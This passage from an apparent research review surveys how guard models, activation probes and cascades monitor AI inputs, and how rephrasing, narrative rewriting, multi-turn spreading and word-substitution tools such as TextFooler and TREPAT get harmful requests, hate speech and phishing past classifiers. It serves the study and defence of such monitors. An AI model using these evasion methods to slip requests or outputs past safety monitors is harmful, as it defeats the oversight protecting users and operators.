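| Chatbot answers with Wikipedia filler | F1 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning models' outputs with Wikipedia filler | F1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Chunking did better than sharpening on every test. It caught every request preceded by harmful examples, probably because the examples are themselves harmful, so nearly every chunk contained something to flag. Detecting such an input is much easier than finding a single harmful passage.

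On the Wikipedia texts, chunking raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. The F1 score understates how much this increase would matter in ordinary traffic, where harmful inputs are rare, because 58% of the texts were unsafe. Few services could tolerate a rate of 29%, but ordinary traffic should be easier to classify than these texts, some of which came from benchmarks of harmless requests that look dangerous.

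Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on the last two tests, from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%, even though neither remedy can overturn a flag that the guard model raised on the whole text. The improvement therefore probably comes from unreadable outputs, which a second attempt can replace with a readable verdict.

The gains from chunking differed greatly between guard models. Averaged over the five tests, two versions of NemotronGuard gained 40 points out of 100, Llama Guard 3 gained 26, and YuFeng-XGuard gained 23. Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 points, and PolyGuard gained nothing. Both already did well on these tests, so chunking had few misses to correct. For PolyGuard, the additional false positives cancelled out the benefit.

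Chunking also takes more compute. The guard model had to process 1.4 times as many tokens as usual for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. With sharpening, it processed 1.5 and 1.8 times as many. But sharpening requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who can send text to a guard model can use chunking.

Chunking also removes context. A chunk may contain an offensive quotation but not the paragraph that condemns it, or only half of a harmful request. Overlapping chunks would help with split requests, but they would take more computing and create more chances of a false positive.

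### Probes that score every token

An activation probe can score parts as small as a single token with very little extra computation, because the language model it monitors has already computed the internal states that the probe reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running one of these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the same input.

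The probes differ mainly in their pooling. In the formulas below, xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the language model's internal state at token j, and yⱼ is the same list after a small neural network has processed it. The lists w, v and q are weights that the probe learns, and a product such as v·yⱼ is a single number.

- **Mean:** score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n. Every token counts equally.
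- **Attention:** score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(q·yⱼ), where both sums cover all tokens. The factor exp(q·yⱼ) determines how much token j counts.
- **Maximum, which the researchers call MultiMax:** score = the highest value of v·yⱼ for any token.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** the probe calculates the attention formula separately for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result.

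Except for the mean probe, each has ten or more heads with their own weights, whose results it combines.

A rolling mean averages the scores within each stretch of tokens, which is a compromise between using the highest single-token score and averaging over the whole input. If every token in a stretch counts equally, one stray token with a score of 4 among nine that score 0 gives a mean of only 0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 give a mean of 4. A single odd token is therefore less likely to cause a false positive, and filler outside the stretch doesn't change the stretch's mean.

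The researchers trained nearly all their probes only on short inputs, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When setting thresholds, they weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

The researchers made long test inputs by combining short requests with entire codebases. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the most that Gemini accepts. The table gives error rates in percent for some of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the inputs itself. The narratives are short attacks that a language model rewrote as stories.

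| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Narratives missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
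| Same probe, maximum over single tokens in use | 8.1 | 1.7 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The mean probe caught most short attacks but missed 99% of the long ones. Attention helped only a little, as expected if it only delays dilution. The selected probe, which the researchers used in their further experiments, missed 3%.

One of the probes that took a plain maximum missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. An input of 900,000 tokens gives such a probe 900,000 chances to be wrong. If errors were independent, about two per million tokens would produce this rate. The 82% may also be partly bad luck, because these probes' results varied widely between training runs.

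Training on long inputs worked about as well as better pooling. After this training, the attention probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs. A developer with the resources to train on long inputs can therefore keep ordinary attention, at least for inputs like those in the training data.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probes. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs the researchers examined closely took a maximum over tokens. The final one missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless long inputs. The search used some feedback from long inputs, so finding a design that handles them is less surprising.

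The differences among the top probes are too small to show which is best. In simulated repeats of the whole training procedure, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's final design about half the time.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a probe with two thresholds handles only the clear cases. It passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags inputs that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger classifier that takes more compute. Engineers used the same idea to detect objects in images as early as 2001.

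*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had already proposed probes as a first stage. Its simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

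When Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every input. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more inputs to Flash eventually increased the errors, because the probe is sometimes right about clear cases that Flash gets wrong. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

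A second stage can also make chunking more practical. Suppose a larger model reviews every flagged part and wrongly confirms one false positive in ten. The false positive rate then falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per part, and from 9.5% to 1% for 100 independent parts. This adds little computation because the larger model reviews only a few parts. However, the calculation assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes, and both may well misclassify the same page as an attack.

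### Why better pooling does not cure rephrasing

For the narratives in the table, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories in which the harmful request is a natural part. To check that the rewriting preserved the payload, they required Gemini's answer to the story to be at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

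The selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives, compared with 9% of short attacks in their original wording. Switching from the mean probe to the selected probe reduced misses on long attacks from 99% to 3%, but on narratives only from 48% to 42%. A rewritten attack may have no part with the wording that the probe has learned to recognise.

Some probes missed far fewer narratives. One missed only 4%, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless long inputs and 70% of a set of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so it flagged many inputs whether or not they were harmful. The selected probe is a fairer comparison. When the researchers took the maximum over single tokens instead of stretches of ten, it missed only 23% of narratives, with slightly more false positives on long inputs. The pooling method therefore makes some difference to how well a probe detects rephrased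 attacks, but even this version's miss rate on narratives was almost three times its rate on ordinary short attacks.

A cascade helps only if the probe is uncertain. If the probe scores a rewritten attack below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends it to the larger model. Flash also missed 21% of the narratives when it classified them on its own, so it would still miss some of the attacks that reached it.

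### Memory across parts

An attacker who spreads harmful content thinly over many parts of an input may leave no part that looks harmful, even without rephrasing. Attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation seem harder for probes to detect. The selected Gemini probe missed 26% of them, although its training data contained only 41 such conversations and most of the test conversations eventually became explicit.

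One response is to give the classifier a memory, so that its score for each part also depends on what came before. A running average is a simple kind of memory. Some of the Gemini probes gave equal weight to each token's score and the previous average. With that weighting, a token ten positions back counts only about a thousandth as much as the current one, so information from an earlier message would have almost no effect.

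In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe to monitor the company's language model, Beam. The probe keeps a summary of the session in 128 numbers, updates it at every token, and learns what to keep in this summary. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than Beam.

They trained it on 52,387 conversations, many of them long sessions in which an AI agent used tools. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and judged whether each chunk was harmful given the conversation so far. The training data included more than a million labelled chunks.

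The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. They measured this rate per session because a single false flag can interrupt a whole session. This accounts for false positives accumulating over a session, without any assumption about whether errors are independent. The table gives results on separate test data, in percent.

| Classifier | Harmful chunks found | Harmful sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged |
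|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Probe without memory | 83.3 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Attention probe | 88.4 | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3, a language model that reads the text | 72.7 | 92.6 | 5.9 |

Memory helped much more with finding the harmful chunks than with deciding whether a session contained any. Beam's internal state at each token already reflects earlier text, which reduced the disadvantage of the probe without memory. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, memory helped more with detecting harmful sessions. The probe with memory found 80% of them, and the probe without it found 76%.

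Finding the right chunk matters if the operator wants to stop an agent before it does damage. The probe with memory raised its first flag before or during the first harmful chunk in 66% of the harmful sessions, later in 28%, and never in 6%.

Similar probes trained with one label per session instead of one per chunk were slightly better at classifying sessions but much worse at locating the harm within them. A defender who only needs to know which accounts to investigate might prefer the cheaper session labels.

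The probe also did well on long harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 coding sessions of up to a million tokens, compared with 1.62% for the attention probe. But these sessions had little to do with cybersecurity, so they were probably easier than the harmless sessions in the main test.

To test the probe against deliberate attacks, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated system had used successfully against Beam. With the probe in place, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. The attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so these results show little about how well the probe would stop an attacker who can try again after being blocked.

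None of these tests fully addresses thinly spread harm. Every harmful session in the main test contained at least one chunk that the labelling model labelled harmful given the preceding conversation. The results show that memory helps a probe recognise such chunks, but not that a probe with memory would detect a session in which every chunk looks harmless even in context.

Memory also makes the probe more likely to flag a chunk when earlier chunks looked harmful. The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in harmless sessions. The researchers looked at some of these false positives and thought many were harmful chunks that had been mislabeled.

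When a classifier scores each part of an input separately, harmless text in one part can't affect the score of another. A classifier with memory lacks this protection, because earlier text can raise or lower a later score, and lowering it would be more useful to an attacker. In the researchers' own synthetic sessions, every method they compared became less accurate at identifying harmful chunks as the preceding text grew longer. The probe with memory remained the most accurate at every length, but only 29 sessions had harmful or harmless chunks after more than 128,000 tokens, and the content of the sessions also changed with length. Nobody had padded these sessions to mislead the probe, so they don't show how much padding would help an attacker.

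## Rephrasing that keeps the meaning

Scoring each part of an input separately doesn't stop rephrasing, because rephrasing lowers the payload's own score. The narratives that got past the Gemini probes are an example. An attacker can learn from a single query whether a new wording scores lower, but not whether it still does what the original did.

### Why new wording can change a verdict

A classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings tend to go with which label. If "verify your account" appears thousands of times in a filter's training mail, almost always in phishing, the filter can become very accurate by relying on that phrase. Nothing in the training data corrects this reliance as long as attackers keep using the phrase.

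The same meaning can be worded in a huge number of ways. If ten words in a sentence each have three acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 4¹⁰ versions, or about a million, even without changes to its structure. Most will sound odd, but if one in a thousand reads naturally, about a thousand remain. The training data contains a few of these at best, so the classifier has to generalise to the rest, and an attacker needs to find only one that it misclassifies.

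This argument doesn't prove that such a version exists, because a classifier could generalise correctly to every rephrasing. One could object that large language models do this, since they learn from far more text than any spam filter and can tell that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

### Whether language models judge by meaning

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They tried an older attack that adds typos, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases the text, regardless of why the classifier flagged it. The attack changed at most 1.2% of the correct verdicts in any test.

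Guard models are often much smaller, and rewording affects them more. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase a set of chatbot answers and discard any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. Six guard models then scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one paraphrase that received a different verdict from the original.

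| Guard model | Original scored 0–0.25 | Original scored 0.25–0.75 | Original scored 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger version | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller version | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian, larger version | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 |
| Granite Guardian, smaller version | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma, larger version | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma, smaller version | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 |

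Paraphrasing often changed confident "unsafe" verdicts, as an attacker would want, but almost never changed confident "safe" ones. Some of those "unsafe" verdicts may have been false positives that the paraphrase corrected. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, although both are harmless refusals. Few answers probably fell into the first column, since figures like 50% and 75% are so round.

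Large language models sometimes change their verdict even when the input stays the same. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same inputs to several models more than once, and the models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts. A study that measures the effect of rephrasing on such models should subtract this rate. Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on a repeated email, so its results in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

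A model can also understand a text without judging it by its meaning. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) compares harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, before and after changes to their form that preserve the meaning. After the changes, the models still followed most of the harmless requests, so they evidently understood them, but they refused far fewer of the harmful ones. This is probably because safety training covers fewer forms of text than general training.

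### Replacing single words

Researchers developed the first automated methods largely on film reviews, which a classifier labels as positive or negative. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) includes a scathing review of a horror sequel, which a classifier labelled negative with 74% confidence. After a few replacements, such as "daft" for "stupid" and "witnessed" for "watched", the classifier labelled the review positive with 51% confidence, though no human reader would take it for praise.

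The best-known program of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It works like this:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes, which shows which words matter most.
2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. It tries each one in the sentence and rejects it if a similarity score suggests that the sentence has changed too much.
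4. If any replacement changes the verdict, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that weakens the verdict most and moves on to the next word.

One classifier labelled this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the label became positive.

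On reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%, using 166 queries per review. On reviews of about 215 words, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, using 1,134 queries per review. When it chose words at random instead of ranking them, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. BERT's classifications therefore depended heavily on a few words in each review, which is consistent with the argument above.

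These accuracy figures count errors in both directions, but an attacker usually wants errors in only one. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a detector label real news as fake but much harder to make it label fake news as real, which is what a publisher of fake news would need.

A more thorough search succeeds slightly more often but takes many more queries. The 2018 program used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared this algorithm with TextFooler's search under the same rules for acceptable replacements. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 95% of short reviews, compared with 91% for TextFooler's search, but needed about 40 times as many queries.

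### Paraphrasing whole sentences

Replacing words leaves a sentence's structure mostly unchanged. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a chosen grammatical form. It might turn "The film bored me" into "What bored me was the film". An attacker can generate one candidate for each form and submit them one at a time until one gets past the classifier.

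Another method from 2018 looks for rewording rules that work on many texts. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, it collects single rewordings that changed a classifier's verdict, turns them into general rules, and keeps the rules that succeed most often. These rules changed more verdicts than rules written by experts. Finding them takes many queries to the classifier, but an attacker can then apply them to new texts without further queries.

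Tonni, Faustini and Dras report in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that sentence-level attacks remained much less common than word replacement. Some of these attacks also changed the style drastically, for instance by making a social media post sound biblical. A post rewritten this way may get past a filter, but few readers would take it for an ordinary one.

### Rewriting with a language model

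Language models can now easily produce many fluent rewrites of a text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, used such rewrites to attack detectors of propaganda, false claims, rumours and extremely partisan news. They allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

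Their program, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. It then breaks the rewrites down into small changes. In one of their examples, the model rephrases "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent," and TREPAT breaks the result into three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease".

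TREPAT applies these changes one by one using beam search, continuing at each step from the five versions that have most lowered the classifier's confidence in its verdict, until the verdict changes. This keeps the text closer to the original than a full rewrite, which usually changes more than it needs to.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each method changed a BERT detector's verdict within 50 queries. The word-replacement method, BERT-Attack, uses a language model to suggest replacements.

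| Task | Average length in words | Word replacement | Full rewrites | Rewrites split into small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 41 | 30.9 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Rumours on Twitter | 320 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Partisan news articles | 709 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 18.5 |

One word-replacement method failed on every news article because it used all 50 queries to find out which words mattered. A version that skipped this step and chose words at random succeeded on 11% of the articles. With 250 queries per text, another word-replacement method began to outperform TREPAT.

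Full rewrites changed the most verdicts, but on short texts they also changed the meaning more. For propaganda, their average similarity to the original was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the split rewrites.

Two linguists compared some of TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-replacement method, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT had preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. In one text, word replacement had turned the newspaper name "Guardian" into "forward", while TREPAT had changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data". But the linguists only chose the better of two texts, so their preferences don't show how often TREPAT's version meant the same as the original.

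Rewriting in a different style worked slightly better than plain paraphrasing. The best instruction was to make news articles more informal and Twitter threads more formal, which suggests that the detectors' decisions depended partly on style. Detectors built on newer models with 2 and 7 billion parameters were not consistently harder to evade than BERT. All these attacks relied on the detector's exact score, but social networks normally show users only the decision.

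The main attack by Sultana and colleagues needs only the classifier's verdict. One language model suggests why the classifier flagged a text, a second turns this into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth rates how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the rewrite fails, the models try again, up to eight times. With GPT-4o, this cost about 7 cents per text. The table gives the percentage of correctly flagged texts for which a rewrite got past the classifier and the fourth model rated it similar enough to the original.

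| Type of text | GPT-4o as classifier | Llama-3-70B as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 61.3 |
| Fake news | 65.5 | 100.0 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 98.9 |

These rates are much higher than the 1.2% for rewording that ignored the reasons for the verdict. Many of the attacks succeeded in the first few rounds, so repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. Knowing why a classifier flagged a text helps to change the verdict, but if the classifier flagged the text for being hateful, the simplest way to do that is to make the text less hateful.

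### Rewrites that have become harmless

Sultana and colleagues found that this happened in some cases. One tweet in their test rated someone from 1 to 10 and referred to them with a crude insult. The rewrite kept the rating but replaced the insult with "this person". The rewrite is still demeaning, but a moderator could reasonably allow it. The instructions for this rewrite were explicitly to remove the hateful and offensive language.

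In a fake news example, the original claimed that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a solar company that later failed. The rewrite claimed only that he had supported the guarantee. This could be true even if the original claim was false, so a classifier that flags the original and passes the rewrite may be correct in both cases.

The rewrites also got past classifiers that the attack had never been tested on. Every successful hate speech rewrite also evaded another hate speech detector. The researchers present this as evidence of a strong attack, but we would also expect it if many of the rewrites were no longer hateful.

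The same problem arises with requests to a chatbot. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* pairs a request for a how-to article on trafficking endangered species with a request for one on protecting them. The requests differ by one word, but a guard model should flag the first and pass the second.

Now suppose an attacker keeps softening the first request until the guard model passes it, and ends up asking why people trade in endangered species. The topic is the same, and much of the wording may be too, but an answer about poverty and demand for traditional medicine won't help anyone smuggle an animal. The request no longer carries the payload, so the guard model was right to pass it.

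But if the chatbot responded to the softened request with smuggling methods anyway, the attacker would have what they wanted, and passing the request would have been a miss. Li and colleagues similarly write that when a request passes after a change made it ask for something less harmful, the pass "is not necessarily a mistake". The request alone often doesn't show whether passing it was a miss, so the Gemini researchers compared the answers to their narratives with the answers to the original attacks.

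*HarmTransform* (2025) reports that some rewrites change the meaning so much that human annotators can't tell them from harmless text, and treats them as noise to be excluded. Leaving them in can inflate the success rate considerably. If 97% of rewritten hate speech passes the classifier but only 40% of those texts are still hateful, the attack has succeeded on about 39% of the originals.

### Testing whether the meaning survived

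Most programs check meaning with a similarity score, which measures how close the embeddings of the two texts are. This score can be high even when the texts have opposite meanings. Sultana and colleagues report a similarity of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum, between a sentence calling a project a complete success and one calling it a complete failure.

They compare this with a spam message that told people to call a number about an important customer service announcement. The rewrite said the recipient's billing had changed and asked them to call the same number. The similarity between the two was only 0.29, although either would suit the spammer equally well.

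A language model can do better. GPT-4o rated the two sentences about the project 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. But Llama-3-70B gave high ratings to some spam rewrites that contained only fragments of the original message.

Human judgement is more reliable, but people's answers depend on what they are asked. Jin and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals, and the average was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28, which is closer to "not sure" than to "agree". Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words are the same. For example, TextFooler changed the meaning of one review by replacing "riveting" with "baffling".

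They then made TextFooler's similarity requirements stricter, until people agreed on average that the rewritten text kept the original meaning, and added a grammar checker. The table gives the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded.

| Texts | Original requirements | Stricter requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |

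The classifier and the search method were the same in both columns, so most of TextFooler's apparent success came from replacements that people would not accept as having the same meaning. For this reason, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the success rate on its own "fundamentally flawed". Removing the grammar checker raised success on short reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the stricter limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

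The stricter figures can also be misleading, because they exclude rewrites that would still work for an attacker. Those figures required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and the rewritten spam message would have fallen far below that. The 10.6% is how often swapping in very close synonyms works, but a spammer can change the text much more.

For an attacker, the best test of a rephrasing is whether it has the same practical effect as the original. The requirements depend on the attack. Tonni and colleagues note that someone posting abuse may not care if the text reads strangely, as long as the insult is clear, whereas a phishing email has to look plausible.

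Many word replacements would fail the second test. When Morris and colleagues mixed short reviews altered by TextFooler with real ones, people told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine out of ten judges thought a human had written that a film was "hampered by its predictable plot", but only three thought so after TextFooler changed the phrase to "restrained by its predictable conspiring".

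### Rewritten phishing emails

Phishing has a fairly clear practical test, which is whether the email gets the recipient to click a link, open a file or reply. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster from Washington State University, Liu and Stirewalt had a language model turn phishing emails into polished business messages. Their detector was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and their collection contained about 82,000 emails.

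Rewriting the emails reduced DistilBERT's recall from 99.7% to 88.0%. Adding harmless words such as "meeting" and "thanks" reduced it less, to 95.9% when the words were at the beginning of the email and 99.0% when they were at the end. The poster states that the rewrites kept their malicious intent but reports no test of this. If some rewrites lost the link or the reason to click it, the true effect was smaller. But an attacker who could try several rewrites of each email would probably do better.

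*AURA* (2026) notes that SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint also did markedly worse in the 2024 test where rewritten phishing emails made Gmail's filter less accurate. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) concludes that defenders will increasingly need models like BERT or GPT-4o. The DistilBERT result suggests that switching to such a model won't be enough by itself, though the two tests used different emails and rewrites.

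Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) report a much larger effect in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, but their study is weaker evidence. They trained DistilBERT and a simpler word-based detector on emails from six public collections. Both detectors were about 99% accurate on ordinary emails but only 64% accurate on 275 emails that earlier researchers had altered by replacing words and characters. The table separates the two kinds of error, in percent.

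| Detector | Test emails | Phishing flagged | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Ordinary | 98.7 | 1.6 |
| Word-based | Computer-generated phishing | 85.0 | none in the test |
| Word-based | Altered | 87.1 | 69.6 |
| DistilBERT | Ordinary | 98.8 | 0.7 |
| DistilBERT | Computer-generated phishing | 89.0 | none in the test |
| DistilBERT | Altered | 90.8 | 75.9 |

Most of the errors on the altered emails were false positives, which don't help a phishing email get through. Recall also fell, but it was slightly lower still on computer-generated phishing emails that nobody had altered to evade a detector. Both test sets came from outside the six training collections, and the study doesn't test the 275 emails in their original form. The detectors may therefore have done worse because the emails were unfamiliar, rather than because they had been altered.

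Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, which did not have this training, to classify emails from another public collection. It flagged only 64% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. This also suggests that the trained detectors' 99% may come partly from wording typical of their training collections, although the comparison isn't direct because the collections differ.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. The models reached up to 95% accuracy, but attacks that refined the emails, inserted instructions or translated them succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Translation is an extreme form of rephrasing because it replaces every word, yet none of the models found fewer phishing emails in Bangla, Chinese or Hindi than in English. The false positive rate rose instead, in Claude's case from 2.4% in English to 30.6%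 in Bangla. However, the reported percentages are consistent with a test of as few as nine phishing emails, which could easily have missed a moderate drop in recall.

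## Rephrasing when the wording is the evidence

A rewritten phishing email is still a phishing email, because the label depends on what the email is meant to get the reader to do. But the detectors that teachers and website operators use to identify machine-written text have to rely on the wording, because the content rarely shows whether a language model wrote it. A student and a chatbot can make the same argument about the same novel. A paraphrase can therefore remove the evidence, and it may even change the correct answer.

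Evasion is also easier here because preserving the meaning matters less. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay can let a paraphrase change some of its points, as long as the essay is still good.

### Who wrote a paraphrase

Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no consistent definition of text written by a language model. In theory, whether a text counts as model-written depends on how it was produced, but a detector has only the finished text.

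In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) found two opposite conventions in earlier research. Studies of evasion treat a machine-written text as still machine-written after it is paraphrased. Other studies have language models paraphrase human texts and count the results as machine-written, which assumes that the paraphraser becomes the author.

To see how much the convention matters, they trained a classifier to recognise seven authors: six language models, and humans as a single group. ChatGPT then paraphrased the test texts. The classifier's F1 score fell by 57% when the original author counted as the correct answer, but by only 7% when ChatGPT did.

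Tripto and colleagues conclude that a paraphrased text's authorship label should depend on what the label is used for. In a plagiarism case, the original author should keep the credit because content matters most. A substantial paraphrase should change the label when the goal is to detect machine text, since style matters most there.

That makes sense for the detector but not always for the person using it. If a chatbot rephrases a student's essay, the wording is the chatbot's but the student did the thinking. If a student rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's essay, the reverse is true. In both cases, a detector that judged the wording correctly would give the wrong answer to a teacher who wants to know who did the thinking.

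Recent studies still disagree about how to label machine text that people have edited. For *Triospect* (2026), five people rewrote more than half the content of 250 machine texts, and the study treats the results as disguised machine text. *MixDetect* (2026) instead estimates how much AI editing a text contains, and its estimate falls when people edit a machine text. It can also classify texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated.

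There is some evidence that human texts edited by a language model form a separate class from fully machine-written ones. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that machine-written texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts and spread their word use more evenly. Edited texts had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than human texts and spread their word use less evenly. A detector trained only on fully machine-written text may therefore miss edited text.

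### What the detectors measure

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. Others use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because machine text tends to contain fewer surprising word choices. For example, after "The results were", a language model might well continue with "consistent", while a person might write "a mess".

The simplest predictability score is the average log probability of the words. DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability drops. The drop is usually larger for machine text, because the original words were close to the ones the model rates most probable. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison with much less computation, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models.

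Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which the malware studies call AUC. It is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. Researchers also report recall at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a school needs.

### Early paraphrase attacks and a store of past outputs

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a language model called DIPPER to paraphrase, using different English translations of the same novels. Paraphrasing texts by the language model GPT-2 once with DIPPER reduced DetectGPT's recall on them from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

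Paraphrasing was less effective against watermarking, in which the language model favours certain words according to a hidden rule and the detector counts them. It reduced the detector's recall from 100% to 57.2%. OpenAI's classifier found 21.6% of the GPT-2 texts even before paraphrasing, and OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on content instead of style. The company running a language model stores everything the model writes. To check a text, it searches the store for a passage with similar content and flags the text if the match is close enough. With 15 million stored outputs, this method detected 97.3% of paraphrased passages based on books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

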